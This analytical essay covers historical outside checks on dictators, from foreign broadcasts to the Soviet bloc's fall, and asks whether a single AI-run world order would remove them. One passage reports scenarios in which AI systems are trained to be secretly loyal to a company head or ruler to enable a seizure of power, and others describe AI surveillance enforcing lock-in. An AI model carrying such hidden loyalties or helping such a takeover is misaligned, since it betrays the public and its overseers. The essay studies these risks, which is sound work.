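Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland. In April 2018 he told South Korea's president that the North's poor transport might embarrass him as a host, because his officials had come home from the Winter Olympics praising the South's high-speed trains. He has nonetheless kept the political system he inherited. Senior officials have good reasons to support him, since they could lose their homes and jobs, or go to prison, if South Korea took over. A few officials posted abroad have defected, including Thae Yong-ho, the deputy ambassador in London, in 2016, and Ri Il-kyu,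 a diplomat in Cuba, in 2023. The government discourages defections by keeping some of its diplomats' relatives at home.

### Foreign broadcasters since 2025

Governments have spent heavily to bring foreign news to people under dictatorships. The United States spent almost $700 million on broadcasting abroad in 2008, according to Kern and Hainmueller. They suspected that audiences might prefer the entertainment to the politics.

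In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency responsible for these broadcasters to cut its work to the minimum required by law. Voice of America, which had broadcast since 1942, put nearly all its staff on leave. The agency also tried to end its grants to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Courts ordered it to restore some of the money, and the European Union gave Radio Free Europe emergency funds. Radio Free Asia laid off most of its staff and stopped producing news at the end of October 2025, though it resumed some broadcasts to China early in 2026. South Korea's new government wanted to reduce tension with the North, so it turned off its loudspeakers on the border in June 2025, and the country's intelligence service ended its own radio broadcasts to the North soon afterwards.

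Chen and Yang's results suggest that most people in a censored country would not notice such losses, because they never looked for foreign news. The minority who listened regularly would lose much more. These stations also reported news from inside censored countries to the rest of the world. In 2017, Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service was among the first to report that China was detaining Uyghurs in large numbers, which it learned partly by telephoning local police stations.

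### When comparison matters

Comparison may restrain a ruler even when few people are paying attention. Salmon notes that voters ignore a small tax rise in the next town but would notice if their own taxes tripled and nobody else's did, so a government that expects this will not triple them. In his model, how badly a government can perform depends on how much support it would lose by falling behind its neighbours, and how much it can lose and still stay in power. Few people notice when it is slightly behind. As the gap grows, people start to talk about it and support falls faster, until nearly everyone who might care has heard and the losses level off. If that happens before the ruler is in danger, no gap is large enough to restrain him.

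Censorship reduces the losses by making people less likely to look for foreign news, as Chen and Yang found, or to believe it. Huang reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese social media carried stories of chaos in various foreign countries that were nearly identical except for the country's name. Someone who had read a dozen of these might well doubt a true report that people abroad were living better.

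Repression lets a ruler lose more support and stay in power, because dissatisfied people can do less about it. French voters can choose another mayor, and Chen and Yang's students could apply to a foreign university. A North Korean who learns how people live in Seoul has had almost no way to act on it since 2020. East Germans had known for decades that West Germans were richer, but tens of thousands of them set out in 1989 because they heard that Hungary had opened its border.

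## How much did pressure from the West contribute to the fall of the Soviet bloc?

The Soviet Union sent tanks into Czechoslovakia in 1968 to end reforms there, but it did nothing to stop Hungary from opening its border to East Germans in September 1989. Many people credit the West with this change, and the Soviet bloc has become the favourite example of what outside checks on rulers can do, because a heavily armed dictatorship gave way without being invaded.

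The fall of the Soviet bloc consisted of three events. Between 1986 and 1989 the Soviet leadership changed its foreign policy, cutting its forces and giving up its claim to decide how its allies governed themselves. The communist governments of Eastern Europe lost power, most of them in the second half of 1989. The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states in December 1991. Whatever caused one of these events need not have caused the others. Britain, for example, gave up an expensive empire after 1945 and kept its system of government.

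### The military burden

The Soviet economy was always much smaller than the American one. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) reports that the CIA put it at 57 percent of American output in 1970, its best year, and that many economists think even that is too high. Matching American military spending therefore took a larger share of Soviet output. If the United States spent 6 percent of its output on defence, the Soviet Union had to spend 10.5 percent. If the Soviet economy then grew a percentage point more slowly each year than the American one, as it did in the decade before 1985, it would need to spend 11.6 percent after ten years to keep up.

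The Soviet Union probably spent more than this, though how much more is uncertain. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) collected these estimates for 1980.

| Estimate | Billion roubles | Percent of gross national product |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9 |
| Official budget, as the government counted it from 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9 |
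| Dmitri Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1 |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2 |
| William Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1 |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3 |

The official figure was a lie. It covered little more than the running costs of the armed forces, while the budget listed the money for weapons and military research as spending on the national economy. Most Western estimates are higher than even the corrected figure, partly because arms factories and their suppliers received subsidies, so the army paid less for a tank than it cost to make. Steinberg, who questioned Soviet statisticians and managers, found 44.7 billion roubles of such subsidies in 1988, when the official bill for weapons was 34.2 billion.

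The CIA estimated Soviet military spending by counting tanks, missiles and soldiers from intelligence reports and putting a price on each, rather than by using Soviet budgets. Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of its critics, took the output of the machine-building industry, subtracted what civilian buyers had received and treated the rest as weapons. With his method, a small percentage error in total output becomes a large percentage error in the remainder.

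Harrison also published a photocopied document that implies a military burden of more than a fifth of output. The British economist Peter Wiles received it, unasked, in 1991 or 1992. Harrison could not establish that it was genuine, and its totals divide into suspiciously round shares, such as exactly 40 percent for maintaining the forces and 25 percent for weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, also spoke of 20 percent, but never made clear where he got the number.

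Even 15 percent is a very heavy burden in peacetime, but it doesn't explain why growth slowed. Harrison points out that if a government pays for its army by holding down consumption, people are permanently poorer but the economy can grow as fast as before. If it cuts investment instead, growth slows only until the stock of machines and buildings has adjusted. The Soviet economy may have adjusted badly because replacing workers with machines was difficult. The timing also counts against blaming the arms race for the economic collapse, which began in 1990, after Gorbachev had started to cut the armed forces.

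### Computers, allies and Afghanistan

Soviet economic growth had been slowing since 1960 and halved between 1975 and 1980. Western industry was changing in ways that Soviet industry could not copy. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made nearly 8.7 million. Soviet generals worried that the next American weapons would depend on microelectronics, and some wanted a crash programme like the one that had produced their nuclear missiles. But the Soviet Union had built those missiles in the 1950s, when its economy was growing fast.

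Western companies were also sharing research costs through alliances and spreading production over many countries. More than 90 percent of these alliances joined firms in North America, Western Europe and Japan. Soviet spies could still steal designs, but Vladimir Putin, then an officer in the KGB, the Soviet security service, recalled that they became frustrated because Soviet industry couldn't use what they sent home.

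The allies in Eastern Europe had become expensive too. Moscow sent them oil and raw materials that it could have sold to the West, and often got back goods that Western buyers would not have wanted. After the trade union Solidarity challenged Poland's government in 1980 and 1981, Moscow also lent large sums to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. At a summit in 1984, it made its allies sign a document under which they were to send the Soviet Union "the products it needs".

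The war in Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union invaded in December 1979, probably mattered less to the budget. By most estimates it cost a few billion roubles a year, perhaps a twentieth of Soviet defence spending as the CIA measured it. Its effect on morale is harder to judge. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died, and more young men tried to avoid the draft, but draft avoidance had been rising before the war, from 27 percent of young men in 1964–73 to 38 percent in 1974–78.

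### The change in foreign policy

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that these costs explain most of the change in Soviet foreign policy. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was feeling them before Gorbachev came to power. It declined to send troops into Poland during the Solidarity crisis, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said in 1980 that the "quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted".

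After Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985, he at first planned to spend more on the armed forces, stepped up the fighting in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to allies in poorer countries. He expected faster growth to pay for it all. But he also feared a new arms race. On 4 October 1986, a week before he met President Ronald Reagan in Iceland, he told the Politburo that "we are already at the limit of our capabilities."

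The faster growth never came, and by 1988 Gorbachev was ready for larger concessions. That December he told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men. The Politburo then discussed telling the public how much defence cost, to head off criticism of the cuts. Gorbachev refused, because people who knew the true cost would think the cuts absurdly small.

The best evidence for Brooks and Wohlforth's view comes from officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas and had good reason to claim that he had thrown away a strong position. If his ideas had driven the change, these officials should have fought it, but few did so effectively. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. He later said that the Soviet Union had to get out of the Cold War because "we simply lacked the power" to oppose the United States and its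 allies. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who hanged himself when the coup collapsed, had written that the country could no longer afford the confrontation.

They also had reasons to agree with him. Gorbachev made Yazov minister in 1987, after a young West German landed a small plane beside Red Square and gave Gorbachev an excuse to dismiss Yazov's predecessor. A general who owed his job to Gorbachev and helped carry out the cuts would naturally remember them as unavoidable. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that nobody can know how many hardliners wanted to retreat and how many merely went along.

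English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that they favoured material causes over the influence of Gorbachev and his fellow "new thinkers". They replied that he had misunderstood their research design. Their article does leave room for ideas to shape particular decisions, some of them very important. Gorbachev had hoped that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would both dissolve and leave the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers, but in 1990 he let a united Germany join NATO. Lack of money weakened his bargaining position, but another leader with the same budget might have held out for more.

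### What officials knew about the West

The Soviet Union's decline seems to have weakened its officials' faith in their system, which losing an arms race does not always do. Brooks and Wohlforth report that Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1984 contain many anxious remarks about the country's declining power. They also cite a review of two dozen memoirs in which loyal party men recalled that knowing about this decline had sapped their morale. The reformers' memoirs nearly always describe the shock of learning how well people lived in the West, or how far ahead its weapons were.

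Some Soviet leaders had seen the West. Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s, and his ally Alexander Yakovlev spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian regimes with rivals must let their future leaders see the outside world or fall behind.

Soviet officials lost heart in the 1980s because they could no longer expect to catch up with the West. The West had been richer for as long as the Soviet Union had existed, but the party had promised to close the gap. Its 1961 programme said that Soviet output per person would overtake America's by 1970, and an official who believed this could put up with shortages for a while. By the early 1980s, the American economy was growing faster than the Soviet one.

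Memoirs are weak evidence of what the writers thought at the time, because everyone who wrote after 1991 knew that the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Politburo transcripts don't have this problem, but they show that leaders were worried about power, which is not the same as losing faith in socialism. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB from 1988, admitted that Soviet technology lagged seriously behind the West's, but he was still willing to use force to keep the Soviet Union together and was one of the chief organisers of the 1991 coup.

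### The failure of reform

The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the Soviet Union of 1985 was stagnant but stable and could have lasted a good while longer. In his account, sincere socialists destroyed it by trying to make it live up to its ideals.

The economic reforms did great damage. From 1988 a new law gave factory managers more control over wages and profits, but the state went on fixing most prices. Managers raised wages, but there was little more to buy, and the shops emptied. The government had also cut its income by restricting vodka sales in 1985, and in 1986 the price of oil, its main export to the West, roughly halved. Brooks and Wohlforth put the budget deficit at 2.4 percent of output in 1986, 8.8 percent in 1988 and 14 percent in 1990. The CIA thought output was still growing slightly in 1989, so the financial crisis came before the slump.

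The journalist Jonathan Steele writes in *Why Gorbachev Failed* that for almost three years Soviet leaders acted as though admitting the country's problems and announcing a solution would be enough to win officials' support. Gorbachev conceded in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had blamed "the psychological difficulties of Party officials" for too long. *The End of the Story?*, a review in The Nation of Archie Brown's history of communism, describes the result as an "unworkable hybrid" of the old closed system and a new open one.

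Political reform did even more to break up the country. The Soviet Union was formally a federation of fifteen republics, each with the right to secede, and barely half of its people were Russian. The Communist Party had held the republics together. In 1988 Gorbachev cut back the party's central staff, which had supervised the republics, and in 1990 the republics held competitive elections. Their new leaders could gain votes and power by defying Moscow. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and in June the Russian republic, led by Boris Yeltsin, declared that its own laws came before Soviet ones. In December 1991 more than 90 percent of Ukraine's voters chose independence.

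The West had some influence on these events. The United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 1940. People there had also seen Poles and East Germans succeed in 1989. But Western governments feared what would happen if a nuclear power fell apart. On 1 August 1991 President George H. W. Bush told the Ukrainian parliament that Americans would not support "suicidal nationalism". The parliament declared independence just over three weeks later.

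### The decision not to use force

The Soviet Union was the outside power that mattered most to the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which it had kept in office. In 1989 it still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany alone, but they stayed in their barracks as the protests grew.

The cost of empire may explain why the Politburo would not invade Poland in 1981, but it is a poorer explanation for Soviet restraint in 1989, because using the troops already in East Germany would have cost little. Outside pressure did give Gorbachev a reason not to use force, since he would have lost the good relations with the West that made arms cuts and loans possible. An earlier Soviet leader might have used force anyway. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964 to 1982, invaded Afghanistan and accepted years of Western hostility and an American grain embargo as a result.

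Gorbachev's own convictions therefore matter a good deal. In a speech in Strasbourg in July 1989, he ruled out the use of force between allies. He was less consistent at home. Soviet troops killed about twenty people at a demonstration in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than a hundred in Baku in January 1990, and fourteen in Vilnius a year later. How much he knew in advance about the killings in Tbilisi and Vilnius is still disputed. But he did not follow them with the general crackdown that his hardline colleagues wanted, and Lithuania's elected government stayed in office.

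### China and other regimes that survived

China's leaders made the opposite choice in June 1989, when their soldiers killed hundreds of people in Beijing, and possibly many more. Western countries stopped selling China arms and suspended loans, but dropped most of the sanctions within a few years. The Chinese were much poorer than Soviet citizens, so the contrast with the West was even greater, but the party kept power.

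But China was under much less military pressure. It had made peace with the United States in the 1970s, it had no bloc of allies to subsidise, and in 1985 Deng Xiaoping announced that he would cut the army by a million men. Its economy was also growing fast, and more than nine in ten of its people belonged to one ethnic group, the Han. Comparing the two countries can't show which of these differences saved the party.

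Chinese officials studied the Soviet collapse for years, and leaders drew different lessons from it. On a tour of the south in early 1992, Deng said that the party had survived 1989 because its economic reforms had made people better off, and that stopping the reforms would be fatal. Xi Jinping put more weight on ideology and the army. In January 2013, shortly after becoming party leader, he told senior officials that the Soviet party had fallen partly because it had repudiated its own history, including Lenin and Stalin, and lost control of its soldiers. His government has since made it an offence to slander the party's heroes.

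Other communist governments survived much worse pressure than Gorbachev faced. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993 after it lost its Soviet subsidies, and the United States tightened its embargo during the slump. North Korea has spent more than a fifth of its output on its armed forces, by American estimates, and its government survived a famine. Neither poverty nor a huge military budget is enough to bring down a regime whose leaders will order soldiers to shoot and whose soldiers will obey. Deng and Fidel Castro had also fought in the wars that brought them to power, whereas Gorbachev was born fourteen years after the Russian Revolution.

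### How strong is each link?

The evidence that outside pressure mattered is strongest for foreign policy. Politburo records, budget figures and the testimony of hardliners all support this, and Soviet leaders had begun to limit their commitments abroad before Gorbachev took over. Outside pressure explains Moscow's decision to retreat much better than it explains the extent of the retreat.

Western pressure also helps to explain why Soviet leaders tried to reform the economy. They measured their country against the United States, and slow growth threatened the Soviet Union's standing as a great power. But the pressure did not determine the kind of reform. Conservative ministers wanted to improve central planning, which would also have meant spending less on the empire, and the arms race did not require Gorbachev to hold elections.

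There is little evidence that Western pressure directly caused the break-up of the Soviet Union, which Western governments tried to prevent. Eastern Europe's communist governments fell after Moscow stopped protecting them, so Western pressure affected them mainly through its effect on Gorbachev. It contributed indirectly to both outcomes by giving him more reason to begin his reforms. He would have had some reason even without Western pressure, because Soviet infant deaths were rising in the 1970s and life expectancy was falling, which had never happened before in an industrialised country at peace.

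## Would a single AI order remove every outside check?

Soviet leaders faced pressure from Western countries that they could neither conquer nor ignore. A single AI order would have no such countries outside it, but some of the ways it could come about would leave more outside checks in place than others.

### How an AI order might arise

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes how one country might outgrow all the others. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A country with AGI could spend its output on more computers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

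Forethought illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*), in which *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace of growth. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 45 years the bigger one produces 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and the smaller one produces 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, so a lead of two to one has become eleven to one. The equation gives the bigger country infinite output after 50 years, so it can only describe a phase of growth. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

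The smaller countries could trade with one another and grow as a single economy, so the leader would need more than half of the world's output to leave them behind. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose roughly eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

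The main obstacle to a single AI order is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Much of the world's machinery is outside America, so American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to German factories, and the robots those factories built would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. America and its allies might try to keep it from authoritarian countries, and a small group that had staged a coup might try to keep it from everyone else.

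A single company would find it harder still, because it would have to own more than half of the world's productive equipment before its rivals matched its AI. Forethought gives the example of a company with $1 trillion of equipment that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion or so that everyone else owns. If the equipment took a year to double, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion in the same nine months. Forethought thought the company would probably fail, though it later added a note that success seemed more plausible.

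The measurable leads in AI today are short. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer gap of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

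Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier in that time was American. Stanford University's AI Index, as Business Today (2026) reports, found that the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can represent several months of work. On Epoch's index, a four-month gap between open and closed models equaled 8 points when the best models scored nearly 160.

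These figures make a lasting monopoly look unlikely at the present pace. Once a developer has released a model, nobody can recall all the copies, so AISI calls the risk of misuse irreversible. But the figures cover only models that people outside the companies can test. If AI systems began to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might matter far more than it does now, and fewer people would know the secrets and be able to leak them.

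Alternatively, someone might seize power in a leading state and then use its AI against other countries. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described two ways this seizure could happen on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The head of an AI company could have its systems train their successors to be secretly loyal to him, and then sell those successors to the government and the armed forces. Or a head of state could have government AI systems trained to obey him personally, and then cancel an election. Either ruler would still have to outgrow, defeat or frighten the other countries.

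States might also set up an AI order by agreement. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers a world in which most of the economic and military powers create an AI-run institution and give it the means to defend itself. Nobody has to win a race, so short leads matter little. But governments would have to create an institution they couldn't later overrule, which they have rarely been willing to do.

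### Military rivalry

A singleton has no military rivals by definition, so its rulers could never lose a war to one and could get away with mistakes that a rival would once have punished. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the harm a custom or ideology could do used to be limited, because communities it badly weakened lost out to others. In a singleton, a ruinous doctrine could last for as long as the order could keep itself supplied. Physical failures, such as a badly designed dam bursting, would still reveal some errors.

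Rivalry might stop helping ordinary people long before the last rival disappeared. After 1806 the Prussian government needed peasants who would fight, which gave its ministers an argument for freeing them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, many governments also built schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A state with AI workers and autonomous weapons could be in danger from its neighbours and still need very little from its people.

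Competition would push states to replace human officers and officials with AI, because a government that insisted on keeping them might fall behind one that didn't. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, adds that a state which taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could lose ground to other states. A single AI order would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep people in office and pay everyone an income, though nothing outside it would oblige it to do so.

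### Emigration when rulers don't need workers

Emigration could stop restraining rulers because people had nowhere to go, or because rulers no longer minded losing them.

How much people could still gain by emigrating depends on the kind of order. Under a world dictator, moving would be pointless. Under an agreement that enforced only a few rules, people could still leave a bad national government for a better one, but they couldn't move out of the enforcer's reach.

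Rulers could stop needing their people even if those people could still choose among two hundred countries. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century, and most governments depend largely on taxes paid by workers. If AI systems did the work, that tax revenue would come from the companies that owned the systems.

If a tenth of the workers leave, the government loses a tenth of the revenue it draws from labour. A state that draws 60 percent of its revenue from labour therefore loses 6 percent of its total revenue, and a state that draws 5 percent loses 0.5 percent. Even if every worker left, the second state would lose 5 percent, less than the first loses when a tenth leave.

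People who leave also stop using hospitals and schools. Suppose that both states spend 40 percent of their budgets on services whose cost falls in proportion to the population, and that the workers take their families with them.

| | State that lives on labour | State that lives on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from labour | 60% | 5% |
| Revenue lost when a tenth leave | 6% | 0.5% |
| Saving on services | 4% | 4% |
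| Net effect on the budget | −2% | +3.5% |

The second ruler makes money when people emigrate. Even if those leaving earned three times the average, he would lose 1.5 percent of his revenue and still gain overall, while the first ruler would lose 18 percent. East Germany was glad to let its pensioners leave but not its doctors, and a ruler with AGI could treat everyone like the pensioners.

The same change would weaken protest at home. In Gehlbach's model of exit and voice, when citizens and the government each get 0.2 if the citizens leave, organising is worth 0.3 to the citizens, before subtracting the effort it takes. If the government would get 0.7 without them, organising would be worth only (1 − 0.2 − 0.7)/2 = 0.05. A government that could do well without its citizens would have little reason to bargain with them.

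Oil states give some idea of how such governments behave. Drago and Laine compare AI with oil because a state that gets its income from either one has less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per head. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Equatorial Guinea didn't produce much oil until the 1990s, which explains part of the difference. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and looks after its people very well, but it was a stable democracy with competent officials before it found oil.

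Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats with oil spend it on their people when they fear a revolt. Until the mid-1970s, Oman's sultan was fighting rebels in the south of the country, whom neighbouring South Yemen armed and sheltered. An outside check could therefore work on a ruler who had little need of his subjects' taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would influence a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, and under a single AI order rebels would have no neighbouring state to arm and shelter them.

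AGI would also give other countries less reason to let emigrants in. A nurse can move abroad for a better job because a hospital there is short of nurses. If machines could do her work, she would have to rely on the host country's generosity. Hadshar points out that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them very little.

All of this assumes that AI becomes able to do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the idea that people will lose power gradually, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If some essential work still needed people, those who could do it would keep their bargaining power. Citizens might also own shares in the AI economy, as Kulveit and colleagues allow, and could threaten to take their wealth abroad. But data centres and power stations are much harder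 to hide or move than Montesquieu's bills of exchange, and a government could seize them.

### Havens

Under a world dictatorship, an exile would find no host beyond the ruler's reach. If separate states shared only certain rules, a journalist who had offended her own government might still find refuge in another member country, but nobody could shelter a person who had broken the common rules. Governments might want to deny refuge to someone building a biological weapon, but the system would be dangerous if the common rules also banned criticism of the order.

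Fugitives have also hidden inside the territory of the regime that wanted them, usually with help. A ruler's own staff sometimes disobey him, as when a servant carried Sun Yat-sen's message out of the Chinese legation. An AI system guarding the room would have carried the message only if its instructions allowed it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could have a loyal AI system watch every person all the time. Banned writing might still circulate, as films did in North Korea, but the people producing it could never work openly the way Jerzy Giedroyc did for more than fifty years at *Kultura*.

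### Comparison without neighbours

People in a singleton could not compare their lives with those of people under another government. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in measuring whether an economy or a state still serves human interests. They write that many such systems have no "external reference points".

Without rival states, people could still compare their government with past ones. But better technology makes the present look good beside almost any earlier time. If AI made everyone five times as rich in thirty years, people would probably think well of their government, even if a better one could have made them ten times as rich. History is more useful for judging things that don't improve with technology. People could read that others had once voted out their rulers or moved abroad without asking permission, as long as the order's rulers didn't censor or alter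 the archives.

People could also compare regions with one another, as Salmon suggested, but this would help them judge their local governors, not the world government. Suppose that a region's growth is the sum of worldwide conditions, the effect of the world government and the effect of the local governor. The northern governor adds 1 point and the southern governor takes 1 away. If worldwide conditions add 5 points and a bad world government takes away 3, the north grows by 3 percent and the south by 1 percent. If worldwide conditions add only 1 point and a good world government adds another, the growth rates are the same. In both cases people can tell that the northern governor is better, but they can't tell whether the world government is good or bad, because it affects both regions equally.

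A world government could learn more by trying different policies in different places, as China did when it opened Shenzhen to foreign investment. But its rulers would have to want to know the results, and no region could show them what life would be like without the order.

AI systems might instead predict the results of policies that nobody had tried. A good forecast could hold the weather and export prices constant, which is impossible when comparing real neighbouring countries. But the systems would have to learn from past events, and the longer the order lasted, the more of their information would come from a single kind of government. People could check a forecast only if the government adopted the policy in question. They would also have reason to distrust any forecaster that the government controlled, and a chart of predicted results is less persuasive than West German television was.

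Rulers would lose this information too. In the mid-1950s Soviet officials could see that American farmers were growing far more corn, and they bought hybrid seed from Iowa even though Lysenko, whose views still dominated Soviet biology, rejected the method behind it. If Lysenko's doctrine had governed farming everywhere, they would have had no better corn to buy, and they might have blamed food shortages on bad weather. A well-meaning world government could make the same kind of mistake for generations without anyone being able to discover it.

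### Leaving Earth

If one order ruled the whole planet, people could emigrate only to space. The loss of their labour would not put pressure on a ruler, because few could go and a ruler with AGI would hardly need them. Emigration could still threaten him if the settlers became a military rival. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that people who escaped a dominant institution could build up their own civilisation until they posed a threat, so the institution might have to prevent unauthorised space travel.

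Forethought thinks a dominant institution could stop people from leaving Earth, though it says any estimate of how much control this would take is speculative. Rocket launches are easy to spot, and satellites already detect them by their heat. A settlement that needed spare parts from Earth would not be independent. AGI would make escape easier in one respect, because a small ship carrying capable robots might be enough to build a colony with its own factories. But the institution would not need to stop anyone if it already occupied every place settlers could reach.

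Much therefore depends on who gets into space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest would have vastly more power than its rivals. Forethought argues that a country with a temporary lead in technology could make that lead permanent this way. If many independent groups left in different directions instead, they could make it permanently impossible for anyone to govern them all.

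Distance alone would not free an order's own colonies from its control. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so a governor there would have to act without instructions, as Roman and Spanish governors often did. But the order could staff its colonies with AI systems that had the same aims as those at home. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such systems could keep those aims across very large distances if they were stable.

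An alien civilisation might already exist, and it could be stronger than ours when the two met. Forethought treats this as the only kind of opponent that a dominant institution could not be sure of suppressing. It cites estimates that we will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even if alien life is fairly common. A single world order might keep developing weapons in case it met one, but that would do little to help the people living under it in the meantime.

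### Closed exits in a world of many states

Exile can become unsafe even without a world government. In the early 1970s, thousands of people fled the military governments of Chile and Uruguay for Argentina. In November 1975, security officers from several South American dictatorships agreed to share intelligence and hunt down one another's exiles, an arrangement known as Operation Condor. The Argentine army took power the following March. In May, gunmen in Buenos Aires kidnapped and murdered Zelmar Michelini and Héctor Gutiérrez Ruiz, two prominent Uruguayan politicians who had taken refuge there.

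These governments were still military rivals, and Argentina and Chile almost went to war over islands in December 1978. So rivalry between states doesn't guarantee that either will shelter the other's critics. Many exiles escaped by going further, to Mexico, France or Sweden, which had not joined the arrangement.

A worldwide arrangement of this kind would be hard to maintain while countries could gain by breaking it. European rulers, for example, competed for scholars, and exiles brought skills and money. If AI systems were better scholars than any exile, countries would have less to gain by sheltering exiles and annoying a powerful neighbour. Governments might then return one another's fugitives even if they agreed on little else.

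States could also become so alike that moving between them would make little difference, as in Orwell's three superstates, where nearly everyone lives in much the same way. This could happen without any agreement among governments, because if they all came to rely on AI revenue, each would have the same reason to neglect its people, and none would look bad by comparison.

Some policies that make it harder to escape a ruler by emigrating have good aims. Sam argues in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation* that countries should sometimes be able to tax their emigrants' worldwide income, to compensate for the harm of losing skilled people. A poor country could use the money to train more doctors. But Eritrea, a dictatorship, already collects a 2 percent tax from its citizens abroad and has refused passports and other documents to people who don't pay. The more governments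 help one another collect such taxes, the less emigrating frees people from their rulers.

Countries that have closed to exiles can reopen to them while independent states remain outside the arrangement. Argentina's generals invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, lost them to Britain in June, and had to hold elections the next year. After an elected president took office in December 1983, Chileans and Paraguayans still living under dictators could take refuge in Argentina again.

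## Would a world order without outside rivals last forever?

A single AI order could not lose a foreign war, as Argentina's generals did, but it could still fall to a palace coup, a revolt or its own mistakes. How long it lasted would therefore depend on how much of the danger to rulers has come from abroad and on whether AI could remove the rest.

No order could literally last forever. The sun will swallow the Earth in seven or eight billion years, and a government that had moved to other stars would eventually run out of usable energy. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a more useful standard in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. He counts an oppressive world order as an existential catastrophe if humanity is much more likely to die out or collapse than to recover when it ends. A tyranny that lasted three hundred years and ended in a war that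 killed everyone would qualify, but Ord would call one that lasted ten thousand years and gave way to free and prosperous cities a "dark age".

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* examines whether an institution could keep the same values for millions of years.

### How dictators lose power

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people they work with. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 316 authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a regular procedure, such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them left.

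| Cause of the leader's fall | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik defines insiders as anyone in the dictator's inner circle, government, army or police, so the term includes the party colleagues who replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 without firing a shot.

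The 5 percent figure understates outside influence as a whole. Crowds brought down Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania in December 1989, but they had the example of four other communist governments that had given way that year. Foreign governments have also encouraged some coups.

Svolik counted leaders, and a regime often survives the fall of its leader. When Hafez al-Assad seized power in Syria in 1970, he overthrew other members of his own Baath Party, which went on ruling for another 54 years. A regime is therefore less likely than a leader to fall in any given year.

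Foreign enemies may matter most to the strongest dictators. Some dictators' allies can still threaten to remove them, but those Svolik calls "established autocrats" have broken their allies and have little to fear from them. Saddam Hussein fell to an American invasion, and Muammar Gaddafi to an uprising that had NATO's air support. Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke. Someone who commanded a world order through loyal machines would probably be more like these men than like the average dictator, and so would gain more from having no foreign enemies.

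### How long states last

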